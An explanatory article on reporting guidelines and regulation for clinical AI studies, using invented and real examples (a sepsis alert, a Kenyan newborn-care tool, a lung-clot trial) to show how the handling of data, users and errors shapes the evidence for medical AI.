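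The more serious omission is trust. A paper can satisfy the whole checklist without showing whether staff relied on the software too much. The figures on agreement partly make up for this, especially if they include how often users followed advice that turned out to be wrong. In the invented study, nurses called a doctor for eight of the 15 patients with false alarms. That may be reasonable caution with a sepsis warning, but it would be worrying if staff had followed wrong advice on drug doses as often.

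Several experts also objected that the list was too long for a single paper. Vasey and colleagues replied that authors can put details in supplements or cite earlier publications, and that they don't have to do every analysis on the list. A team that didn't measure a learning curve, for example, can meet that item by saying so and explaining why. This is a fair answer for a guideline about disclosure, and it lets small teams with little money comply. But a paper can also meet all 27 items with little of the human factors research that the guideline was meant to encourage.

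### What "no harm" means in a small study

The table's most reassuring entry is that the team found no harm. A calculation called the rule of three shows how little comfort that gives. Suppose each patient has the same chance *p* of being harmed, independently of the others. The chance that *n* patients all escape harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm, statisticians usually set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

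(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 80 patients, the limit is 3/80, or 3.75%. If the alert harmed 3.75% of patients, a study of this size would find no harm about one time in 20. A hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month would then see 37 or 38 people harmed every month. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 patients without a single harm, as many as in a large phase 3 drug trial.

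The limit of 3.75% is also optimistic because it assumes that the team would notice every harm. Some harms could happen only to certain patients. Only 19 patients had an alert, so the limit is about 15% for harms that follow an alert, such as an unnecessary antibiotic. The small sample also limits what the study can show about missed cases. Even if the software flagged all four patients who developed sepsis, it might still miss many cases, since software that misses half of all cases would flag all four one time in 16.

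The number of nurses matters too. Suppose one nurse in ten would come to rely on the alert so heavily that she stopped checking patients it hadn't flagged. A study of 12 nurses would have a 28% chance of including no one like that, so the researchers could miss the problem.

In the AMIE study, a doctor watched each patient's conversation with the chatbot live and was told to step in if someone was at immediate risk of harm, the chatbot seriously distressed the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. No doctor had to step in during 100 conversations. By the rule of three, the true rate of interventions could still be as high as 3%.

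It could also be higher in other patients, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem. A conversation without a stop could still contain mistakes, since the doctors were told to correct any errors with the patient afterwards. The study supports running a larger one with similar supervision, but it provides little evidence about what would happen without supervision. Brodeur and colleagues reported the study under TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for studies of language models, although DECIDE-AI also covers early live studies like this one.

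### A newborn-care tool in Kenya

Some researchers use DECIDE-AI for studies it was not written for. *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)* tested a prescribing assistant with 45 health professionals in a simulation and reported following DECIDE-AI. All 15 people who used the assistant prescribed accurately, compared with seven of the 15 who used the hospital's ordinary guidelines. The result is promising, but no patient received any of those prescriptions, and the DECIDE-AI glossary separates clinical studies from simulations. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) confusingly describes the guideline as one for "pre-deployment" evaluation. The term seems to mean a pilot before wider adoption, but a reader could easily think that the software has not yet affected anyone's care.

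*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports a live study that did use the guideline. The study tested AIFYA, a tablet program that combines a language model based on GPT-4 with Kenya's national protocols for newborn care. A nurse or doctor enters details such as the baby's vital signs and gestational age. The program returns a checklist of recommendations, each linked to the relevant protocol page, and the user has to accept, change or reject each one before continuing. AIFYA also works offline, which would have spared the Thai nurses some of their delays. Staff ran 35% of sessions this way.

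The paper gives much of the information about users that DECIDE-AI calls for. Before using the program, staff took a two-day course and had to score at least 80% on a test, and 50 qualified. None of the 33 who answered a survey had used AI or decision support software before. The numbers of cases and sites are less clear. The main table lists 532 babies at three hospitals, but other parts of the paper give 550 cases and either two or four sites.

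Two specialists in newborn care independently rated the program's advice in 118 scenarios, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 88 recommendations correct, 18 partially correct and 12 incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. The link to the protocol was right in 113 scenarios, so at least seven of the incorrect recommendations came with a correct link. A user who reads the linked page carefully might catch the mistake, but one who only sees that the link is genuine might be falsely reassured. In a set of 40 difficult scenarios about doses and fluids, four recommendations were incorrect. Most of the problems there involved adjusting for the weight of extremely premature babies, and the developers used them to improve the program's dosing.

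The researchers chose scenarios in which staff had entered complete information. That made the advice easier to judge but left out babies whose records had gaps, just as the offline test in Thailand left out blurred and dark photographs. The program may do worse with those babies, and the published accuracy doesn't measure how much worse.

Staff also followed the national protocols more closely as the study went on, and the odds of their doing so rose by about 5% a month. Kuria and colleagues rightly caution against crediting AIFYA for this, since they had no comparison group and staff who knew researchers were watching may have behaved differently. The course also included a refresher on the protocols, which may have contributed.

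The most important missing result is whether staff followed the advice. AIFYA's safety depends on people rejecting its mistakes, and the program recorded every recommendation they accepted, changed or rejected. But the expert review covered only the recommendations themselves. This gap is common, as none of the 11 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

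Of the 33 staff surveyed, 17 said their main concern was becoming too dependent on the technology. Kuria and colleagues propose controlled trials as the next step. Before enrolling another baby, they could use their existing records to check how often staff accepted advice that the specialists judged to be wrong.

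## What do SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI ask of randomized trials?

A controlled trial of AIFYA, the newborn-care program from Kenya, would need two documents. Before enrolling any babies, the investigators would write a protocol saying whom they planned to study, how staff would use the program and what they would measure. Funders and ethics committees would read it when deciding whether to support the trial. After the trial, the investigators would publish a report of what they did and found. SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) is the general checklist for protocols, and CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the general checklist for reports. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items for the protocols of AI trials, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 for their reports.

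One group of experts produced both lists through the survey and meeting described earlier. Voters scored each candidate item separately for protocols and for reports, but the two lists were almost identical. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) classifies three of the SPIRIT-AI items as elaborations, which add detail to something already in SPIRIT, and the other 12 as extensions, which are new. CONSORT-AI has three elaborations and 11 extensions. It lacks only the SPIRIT-AI item on earlier evidence for the system.

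### Comparing the plan with the report

A reader with both documents can see what changed between them. In an invented example, five hospitals run a trial of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. These clots can kill quickly, so the software alerts the emergency doctor before a radiologist reads the scan.

| Subject | Protocol | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the software | 2.0 throughout | 2.0 for seven months, then 2.1 for five |
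| Users | Emergency doctors who have taken a one-hour course | Emergency doctors, a third of whom missed the course |
| Response to a warning | Start treatment immediately if the software puts the chance of a clot above 80% | Doctors usually waited for the radiologist |
| Main outcome | Deaths within 30 days | Time from scan to treatment |

If patients got treatment sooner, the trial would look like a success from the report alone. But the protocol shows that the investigators had set out to prevent deaths. Too few patients may have died for a useful comparison, or the software may have made no difference to deaths.

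Switching the main outcome also makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose the investigators measure ten unrelated outcomes for software that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, and investigators who could choose the main outcome afterwards could pick that one. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, point out that naming the main outcome in a protocol makes such undeclared changes less likely.

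The AI items extend the comparison to the software and the people using it. Liu and colleagues want authors to report any difference between the protocol's instructions for using the output and how clinicians actually used it. In the example, doctors rarely treated patients based on the software's output alone. A hospital that adopted the 80% rule because of this trial would be adopting a practice the trial had hardly tested.

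There can be good reasons to change the software. Version 2.1 might have corrected an error in version 2.0 that could have harmed patients. But readers need to know when the software changed so they can ask whether the results differed before and after.

All of this depends on readers being able to find the protocol. While writing SPIRIT-AI, Cruz Rivera and colleagues knew of no published protocol for an AI trial. Journal editors also told the group that the protocols and reports they received often left out details such as the algorithm's version and the expertise of its users.

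### Purpose, evidence, setting and version

Authors have to state the system's intended use in the title or abstract, then explain it in the introduction, including who will use the system and at what point in a patient's care. This guards against citing evidence for one use to support another. The same software could replace a radiologist, advise one, or settle a disagreement between two. In the lung clot trial, a radiologist still reads every scan, so the result can't justify sending patients home just because the software found nothing.

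The title or abstract should also mention AI, partly so that people can find the trial. The guideline group admitted that its own search of the trial registry would miss older programs that their makers called expert systems or clinical decision support systems, even though these share many of the same risks.

SPIRIT-AI's extra item requires the protocol to describe earlier evidence for the system, published or not, or to state that there is none. Authors should consider whether that evidence came from a similar use, setting and group of patients, and describe any changes to the system since then. In the staged scheme, the results of offline, silent and early live studies belong here. A protocol can comply by stating that nobody has tested the software on live data, but an ethics committee would then have good grounds for refusing the trial. CONSORT-AI covers part of this in its item on versions,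 which requires authors to say whether the trial used the same version as the studies that justified it.

They must also describe what each site needed to run the system, such as a particular make of scanner, special computers or, as in the Thai eye clinics, a connection to remote servers. If sites adjusted the algorithm, the report should describe how. If each of the five hospitals had retrained the clot software on its own scans, for example, the trial would have tested five slightly different models, and a sixth hospital would need to know how to make its own.

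The version matters for a similar reason. If version 2.0 missed 10% of clots and version 2.1 missed 5%, the average over the whole trial would be wrong for both. A hospital reading the report may also be about to buy version 3, which could have a different miss rate.

### Sixty unreadable scans

Three items deal with the data the system receives. Authors should state how staff obtained and selected the data, what standard the data had to meet, and what happened when data did not meet it. How unusable data are handled can greatly affect a trial's result.

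Like DECIDE-AI, both guidelines separate entry criteria for patients from entry criteria for data. In a randomized trial, the timing of the data check also matters. If staff scan patients before randomization, those with unusable scans never enter the trial. If staff scan them afterwards, those patients are already in the trial, and the report has to explain why they were excluded from the analysis.

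Suppose 1,000 patients are eligible for the lung clot trial, and 60 have scans that the software can't read. Many of the 60 were too breathless to keep still, so as a group they are sicker than the rest. With usual care, 10% of patients with readable scans die within 30 days, compared with 30% of those with unreadable ones. The software lowers the death rate among patients with readable scans to 8%. But when it can't read a scan, staff repeat the scan before starting treatment, and the delay raises the death rate among those patients to 40%.

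The table gives the average result to expect from four ways of handling the 60, if chance divides them equally between the groups.

| What the investigators do | Patients analysed (software, usual care) | Deaths with software | Deaths with usual care | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan everyone, exclude the 60, then randomize | 470, 470 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 points |
| Randomize, scan, and count everyone | 500, 500 | 9.9% | 11.2% | 1.3 points |
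| Randomize, scan, and drop unreadable scans from both groups | 470, 470 | 8.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 points |
| Randomize, scan, and drop unreadable scans from the software group only | 470, 500 | 8.0% | 11.2% | 3.2 points |

Excluding the 60 before randomization gives a fair comparison, but only for patients whose scans the software can read. Counting everyone measures the effect of introducing the software into an emergency department, including the harm done by repeat scans. Both approaches are legitimate, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the second, because it must also treat breathless patients whose scans the software can't read.

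Dropping unreadable scans from both groups produces the same figures as excluding them at the start, but it also hides the patients whom the software harmed. It works only if someone judges the usual-care group's scans by the same standard, even though the software never had to read them.

The last row compares healthier patients with a full range of patients. This mistake is easy to make because the software automatically rejects scans in its own group, while nobody checks scans in the other group. Even if the software had no effect on anyone, the trial would appear to show that it had cut deaths from 11.2% to 10%.

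How much the 60 patients matter depends on their share of the total. If a fraction *u* of scans is unreadable, the software reduces deaths by *b* points among the other patients, and rejection increases deaths by *h* points among those it affects, the overall benefit is

(1 − *u*)*b* − *uh*

With *u* = 0.06, *b* = 2 and *h* = 10, this is about 1.3 points, as in the table. The benefit disappears when *u* reaches *b*/(*b* + *h*), here one in six. The software in the Thai clinics rejected more than a fifth of photographs. At that rate, the clot software would cause more deaths than it prevented, while a trial limited to readable scans would still show a benefit of two points.

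CONSORT-AI leaves the choice of analysis to investigators but requires them to disclose the minimum standard for the data, how much data was missing or unusable, and how this changed patients' care. The repeat scans would therefore have to appear in the report. Where relevant, investigators should give the same information for the comparison group, since a radiologist may also struggle with a blurred scan.

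### Who used it and what they did with the answer

Some systems depend on a person to choose what they analyse. A pathologist may select part of a tissue slide, or a doctor performing a colonoscopy may pick the video clips for software to search for growths. If the pathologist selects the wrong part, the software may miss a cancer it would otherwise have found. Authors therefore have to report what people did with the data, how much expertise they needed and what training they received. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a mistake came from the user or the algorithm.

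The skill involved in choosing the clips also limits where the result applies. A trial in which specialists choose the clips provides little evidence about a clinic where trainees would choose them.

Authors must then describe what the system produces. It might be a diagnosis, a percentage, an alarm, a recommended action, or an action the system takes itself, such as adjusting the flow of a drug. Liu and colleagues' example is a program that estimates the chance that a mark on the skin is cancer. The report should explain what doctors were meant to do with that figure, such as removing the mark if the chance exceeded 80%. A trial of the same program with a threshold of 50% would lead to more operations and probably fewer missed cancers, so its results could be very different.

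The report should describe the comparison group's information in the same way. If doctors in the usual-care group also received a risk score, perhaps from an older formula, the trial measured how much the AI added to that score. A reader who assumed these doctors had no score could seriously underestimate the AI.

These items are less demanding than the human factors part of DECIDE-AI. A trial report can meet them by describing the planned use, the training and any departure from the plan, without reporting a learning curve or a usability score. That makes sense if an early live study has already covered them, but if the investigators skipped that study, readers may never get the information.

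### When the software is wrong

Protocols should describe any plans to identify and analyse performance errors, and reports should give the results. The experts repeatedly discussed safety. AI can fail in ways that are hard to predict or detect. For example, a change invisible to a doctor in an image can completely alter the software's answer. A faulty program can also make the same mistake in every hospital that installs it.

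An average can hide such a fault. Suppose the clot software finds 95% of clots at four of the five hospitals but only 70% at the fifth, which uses a different make of scanner. If each hospital has 100 patients with clots, the software finds 450 of the 500, or 90%, which may look acceptable. But 30 of the 50 missed clots are at the fifth hospital. An analysis of the errors would reveal this pattern, and other hospitals with that scanner would know not to use the software yet.

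The item lets investigators decide what counts as a performance error, from slightly lower accuracy than expected to a failure to give any answer. Two trials of similar software can therefore report very different numbers of errors. Investigators can also skip the analysis if they explain why. Liu and colleagues note that AI can be systematically biased against some groups, and they encourage authors to compare error rates between groups of patients, but the checklist doesn't require it.

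The last item requires authors to state whether and how other people can obtain the system or its code, and under what restrictions. A company can comply by stating that nobody outside it may have either. That is still useful, because readers then know that independent researchers can't run the software on their own scans to look for faults like the one at the fifth hospital.

### Software that keeps learning

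The most important omission from both guidelines is software that continues to train on new data while clinics use it. The experts discussed these systems at length but left them out because the field was at an early stage and had no "tangible examples in healthcare applications". They promised to return to the subject in future versions.

This reason is only partly convincing. The group had very few examples of AI trials of any kind, yet it argued for writing guidelines early because the field was moving fast. It could have applied the same argument to continuous learning, which Park and colleagues already treated as a serious problem for phased testing in 2020. But items written without a single real system to examine might have been wrong, and many authors would have had to fill them in needlessly.

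The item on versions is also hard to apply to a system that doesn't stay the same long enough to have a version number. If the clot software retrained itself every night, a year-long trial would involve about 365 versions. A useful report would need to describe the data it learned from, any limits on how far it could change, and its accuracy month by month. CONSORT-AI has no items designed for this. Cruz Rivera and colleagues did warn that even small changes to software, including unintended ones, could seriously affect safety after adoption. They called for developers to record each change under a version number and to keep monitoring the system.

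The guidelines also reflect the uses of medical AI in 2020, which were mostly detecting disease, making diagnoses and identifying urgent cases. The group expected to reconsider the items when AI began to serve as a treatment. For example, a chatbot that counsels people with depression takes whatever a patient types as input, so a minimum input quality is hard to define, and it may word its reply differently each time.

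Other groups have since written checklists for generative AI, which produces text or images. Huo, Collins and colleagues reviewed these in 2025 in *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*. The checklists they described cover tasks such as building language models and evaluating chatbots' health advice. None was specifically for randomized trials, and the reviewers advised trial authors to keep using CONSORT as well.

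### New general checklists, old AI extensions

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend SPIRIT 2013 and CONSORT 2010, which new editions replaced in 2025. The group that wrote the new editions updated the two guidelines together to make the wording more consistent between protocols and reports. It surveyed 317 participants and held a meeting of 30 experts. Unlike the group behind the AI extensions, it set no voting threshold at the meeting and used polls only for advice.

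The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) has 34 items. It adds two, revises five, and deletes or merges five. CONSORT 2025 has 30 items. It adds seven, revises three and deletes one. Both have a new section on open science and an item on how patients and the public took part in the trial, and both give more attention to harms.

Several changes to CONSORT are useful for AI trials. Authors now have to report any entry criteria for the sites and for the people delivering the treatment, such as the emergency doctors in the clot trial. They must also report how staff delivered the treatment in practice, which would include the doctors' habit of waiting for the radiologist. They have to define who is in each analysis and in which group, which would expose the mistake in the last row of the table on unreadable scans. CONSORT 2010 called for the location of the protocol "if available". The new item drops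 those words and adds the statistical analysis plan.

CONSORT 2025 still has nothing specific about algorithm versions, unusable input data or the analysis of an algorithm's errors. It includes an item on where readers can find the trial's statistical code, but that code is for analysing the results and may have nothing to do with the AI. The old item on generalizability (how far the findings apply elsewhere) is now part of the item on limitations. CONSORT-AI relied on the general checklist for generalizability and added no items of its own for a report's discussion section.

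AI trials therefore still need the extension. Hopewell and colleagues state that researchers should stop using CONSORT 2010 but continue with the existing extensions until their authors can align them with the new edition. For AI trials, this means using a 2025 checklist with a 2020 extension whose item numbers no longer match. CONSORT-AI puts the algorithm's version and data under item 5, which used to cover the trial's treatments but now covers funding and conflicts of interest. The treatments have moved to item 13. CONSORT-AI puts performance errors under item 19, which used to cover harms but now covers who could see the random sequence. The mismatch makes the two checklists awkward to complete together, but it doesn't change what authors should disclose.

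The length of the checklists may be a bigger obstacle. The first CONSORT checklist, in 1996, fitted on half a page. According to *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles*, an editorial in the *BMJ*, the detailed 2025 checklists take up 24 pages for SPIRIT and 12 for CONSORT, and CONSORT has 32 extensions and SPIRIT ten. A trial that randomized doctors to work with or without an AI tool could need the general checklist, the AI extension and the extension for cluster trials.

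Some evidence suggests that the effort is worthwhile. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review covering 16,604 trials. Those in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than those in journals that didn't. The review can't prove that CONSORT was the cause, because journals that endorse it may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors.

No revision of either AI extension appears to be close. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes better reporting of health research, keeps public lists of guidelines in development. In August 2026, neither *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* nor *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*, which has a section on AI, included a revision of SPIRIT-AI or CONSORT-AI, though a group could be working on one without having registered it. Other extensions have moved faster.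 Baba, Smith and colleagues' *SPIRIT-Children and Adolescents (SPIRIT-C) 2026 extension statement* covers trials in young people, and the network's lists include planned extensions for non-inferiority trials and for treatments that involve dogs. Researchers planning an AI trial still work from items that experts agreed on in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

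## Do studies follow the guidelines, and must a system pass the stages before use?

Researchers can ignore DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI unless a journal or funder insists on them, and few journals do. Developers can also skip most of the stages the guidelines cover. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule requiring an AI tool to go through a silent evaluation, an early live study and a randomized trial before clinics use it.

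### What a score of 90% leaves out

A 2024 review by researchers working with the CONSORT-AI group covered 65 randomized trials from roughly the first two years after the guideline appeared. The researchers scored each trial report on the 14 AI items and on the general CONSORT items, which they divided into 37 parts. The median trial reported 90% of the resulting 51 items.

Ten of the 65 reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and 41 named no guideline. The median score was 96% for reports that mentioned CONSORT-AI and 84% for those that named no guideline. The checklist may have helped, but careful authors are also more likely to look for one. Of the 52 journals that published the trials, three recommended or required CONSORT-AI, and 35 recommended or required the general checklist.

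The median of 90% comes from a score that weights every item equally. A report could omit the algorithm's version, the protocol, the entry criteria for data, the handling of unusable data and the analysis of errors, and still score 46 out of 51, or 90%. On the AI items alone, the median was 86%, or 12 out of 14. A report would get that score if it left out only the version and whether anyone else could obtain the software.

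Trial reports often left out details that another team would need to repeat the trial. Of the 65 trials, only 20% gave the software version, 42% addressed access to the software or its code, and 31% gave access to the full protocol. All 65 stated what the software was for and what it produced, but it would be hard to write a paper without that information.

Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, examined 19 trial reports and 21 protocols published up to November 2024. They scored only the AI items and found 65% of them in the reports and 68% in the protocols.

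| Item | Reports that included it (of 19) | Protocols that included it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use in the patient's care | 19 | 21 |
| Version of the algorithm | 12 | 11 |
| Entry criteria for the data | 5 | 2 |
| Handling of poor or missing data | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis of performance errors | 2 | 5 |
| Access to the system or its code | 3 | 3 |

The 65% is best compared with the 86% that the earlier reviewers found on the AI items. Some of the gap may come from stricter marking. The earlier reviewers judged that every trial had specified the software's output, whereas Zhong and colleagues judged that only 15 of their 19 had.

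The figures on poor data matter most, because the handling of unreadable scans could more than double the apparent benefit in the invented lung clot trial. In 17 of these 19 trials, readers couldn't have told whether the handling of poor data had inflated the result. The checklist may be partly to blame, since the 2024 reviewers found it hard to separate the item on poor data from the one on entry criteria, and struggled to define a "performance error" for a chatbot that provides counselling.

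### Early studies say little about users

Reviews of early studies have found much lower scores. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* examined 19 studies of software for detecting glaucoma and found that they covered 84.7% of DECIDE-AI's generic items but only 30.3% of the AI items. None of the studies reported how researchers had trained the users, whether the software had malfunctioned or how easy it was to use.

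Those percentages probably make early live studies look worse than they are. Nine of the 19 papers were published before DECIDE-AI. The reviewers also had trouble telling which studies were live, so they treated patients' informed consent as the sign of a live study. But researchers may need consent just to collect eye scans for an offline test, where nobody uses the software and there is no user training to report.

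*Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) used stricter criteria, including only studies that used a tool in real care and compared the results with a control group. Of the 5,987 citations found, only six studies qualified, three of them randomized. The six studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI items. None mentioned whether the AI had made errors, and only one described the AI's users.

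According to Gupta and colleagues, most of the studies didn't report whether clinicians had acted on the tools' advice, which makes the results difficult to interpret. Several of the tools predicted when a patient could come off a ventilator. In a survey about one of them, only a quarter of intensive care doctors said they used it regularly. If patients do no better with such a tool, its predictions may be poor or the doctors may be ignoring them, and a hospital would respond very differently to each.

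### Can language models do the checking?

Checking a trial report against a guideline by hand can take hours. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) describes an attempt to automate this. In April 2024, researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic 41 trial reports and asked whether each report included each of 11 CONSORT-AI items. They then compared the answers with a published human review. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the reviewers on 86.5% of items, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, on 61.9%.

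Simple agreement can overstate how well a checker performs. If the trials had reported 80% of the items, a program that always answered "reported" would have scored 80%. The models did worst on the entry criteria for data, where their agreement averaged 48.8%, about the same as tossing a coin. The researchers also read the 41 reports themselves, and their agreement with the published review was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

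Today's models are far more capable and would probably do better, but they can't resolve the ambiguity of an item that experts interpret differently. Clearer wording would therefore help both people and software.

### A full report of a bad trial

A trial can score high and still be unsound. The lung clot trial could score 100% if its investigators openly reported dropping unreadable scans from the software group only, while a well-run trial would score lower if its report left out the software version.

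A low score can also mean either that the study was weak or only that the paper left something out. The researchers in the respiratory studies may never have looked for errors, or they may have looked, found none and not reported it. Zhong and colleagues found no significant link between how fully a trial was reported and whether its main result was positive, but with 19 trials they could have detected only a strong link.

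Complete reporting is still valuable because a reader who knows which patients the investigators dropped can discount the result or ask for a new analysis.

### What the FDA and the EU require

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market without a trial. An FDA bulletin lists three routes to market, and *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) counts the devices that had taken each one by August 2024.

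| Route | What the maker has to show | AI devices (of 903) |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | 877 |
| De Novo request | A new type of device, with no equivalent on sale, is safe and effective | 22 |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective, according to clinical evidence | 2 |

The other two devices were exempt from 510(k) review. Under the 510(k) route, a company could seek clearance for new lung clot software by comparing it with an older product that does the same job. If the older product was cleared by comparison with a third, there might be no live study of any of the three.

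The makers of 505 of the 903 devices reported a clinical performance study. Another 218 devices had no such study, according to the public documents, and there was no information either way for the remaining 180. A clinical performance study need not involve live use. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing records, 41 followed patients forward without randomization and 12 were randomized. So 53 devices (5.9% of the 903) had a study known to be prospective, including the 12 (1.3%) with a randomized one. The true shares could be much higher, because the documents didn't give the design of the other 259 studies.

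Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. They linked 34 of the devices to a registered trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to function.

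The count of three in the title is probably too low. The researchers took trial numbers mainly from the FDA's public summaries, so they could easily have missed trials that began after clearance. They also acknowledge that they may have missed companies' unpublished studies. Windecker and colleagues had found more prospective studies on a shorter list of devices. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten trials with patient outcomes, the true figure would still be only about 2% of devices. The census included no other kinds of device, so it can't show whether AI is unusual in having so few of these trials.

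FDA clearance does involve a substantive review. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency describing its work as a "focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", including whether the studies covered a suitable range of patients. Reviewers may see evidence that the public summary omits, but a hospital choosing between two products can't use that evidence.

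In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to carry out a clinical evaluation, but they can often base it on existing data. They normally have to run a new clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices, the highest risk class. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* identifies Prof Valmed as the first large language model to receive the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU. Prof Valmed answers clinicians' questions by searching a selected set of guidelines and published research, and was certified in 2025 as a class IIb device, one class below the highest. The article also criticizes regulators for giving too little guidance on how to evaluate such products. There is no EU figure to compare with the American ones, partly because, as Windecker and colleagues point out, there is no dedicated public list of AI devices with the CE mark.

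### Do untested devices cause more trouble?

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked recalls of the same 903 devices. Makers recalled 17 of the 218 devices with no clinical study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%).

The threefold difference may not be due to testing, because the devices also differed in other ways. Those that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and a 3.7% chance with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges overlap almost completely, so the results are consistent with either a real protective effect or none.

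It found that the most common type of problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how people used them, including failures to use them as the maker expected. An early live study might detect such problems, which an offline test of accuracy can't.

### Software that isn't legally a device

None of these counts includes decision support that falls outside device law. Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by a law firm, and a guide from the CITI Program, which trains research staff, discuss the four conditions that software must meet:

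- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision without driving it.
- The professional can review the reasons for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The lung clot software fails the first condition because it reads CT scans. Software that checks prescriptions for drug interactions can meet all four. The hospital's sepsis alert is harder to classify, because regulators might treat its hourly vital signs as a pattern. Showing nurses the test results behind each alert, as the hospital did from week 4, would at least help it meet the last condition. Tools that give recommendations to patients generally count as devices.

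The FDA relaxed its policy on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance classed software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the agency now intends not to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had accused the agency of adding conditions that Congress never wrote and holding back innovation. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that a day later the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices.

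The exclusion depends on what the software does and who uses it, so a program can qualify without any evidence that it is accurate. The law relies on professionals to catch mistakes by checking a program's reasons, but the Kenyan newborn study didn't report whether staff had checked them.

These differences are one reason it makes sense that DECIDE-AI is not tied to any regulatory process. The same program might be a device in one country but not in another, or might stop facing device rules when an agency rewrites its guidance, as happened in January 2026. Clinicians would need the same information about its errors and its users in every case. But this independence also means that no regulator has to reject a product because its developers skipped the early live study or reported it badly.

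### Should every tool need a trial?

Industry groups argue that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly fitted rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It contrasted software that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with software that recommends an immediate change of medication. It also asked the FDA for examples of when a silent evaluation would provide enough evidence.

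The Chamber's members would save money under lighter rules, but the practical problem is real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two death rates that average *p*, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*<sup>2</sup>

Deaths fell from 11.2% to 9.9% with the lung clot software when the investigators counted all patients. A trial would need about 9,000 patients per group to detect that difference. For software that only sharpens an image or saves a doctor a few minutes, any effect on deaths would be far smaller, and a trial to detect it would be too large to run. The company might also replace the tested version before the trial ended, a difficulty that Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge.

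They nevertheless argue that under the present system, doctors and patients cannot tell whether a device helps. Investors reward start-ups for getting clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, so companies have little reason to pay for a trial that might go badly. Trials also tend to exclude people the device will later be used on. Almost all of the 34 trials they found left out children, and many left out pregnant women.

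Their most striking example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used real counterpart of the hospital's alert. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while sending alerts about 18% of all hospitalized patients. This is good evidence against trusting a developer's accuracy figures, but weaker evidence for compulsory randomized trials, because a hospital could discover such a failure by running the software silently on its own patients for a few months.

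Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing a device on varied existing records before clearance, in a live study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and afterwards in a trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes that matter to patients. They don't want every device to have to prove that it saves lives before going on sale. They call the last trial phase 2, a term that already has other meanings.

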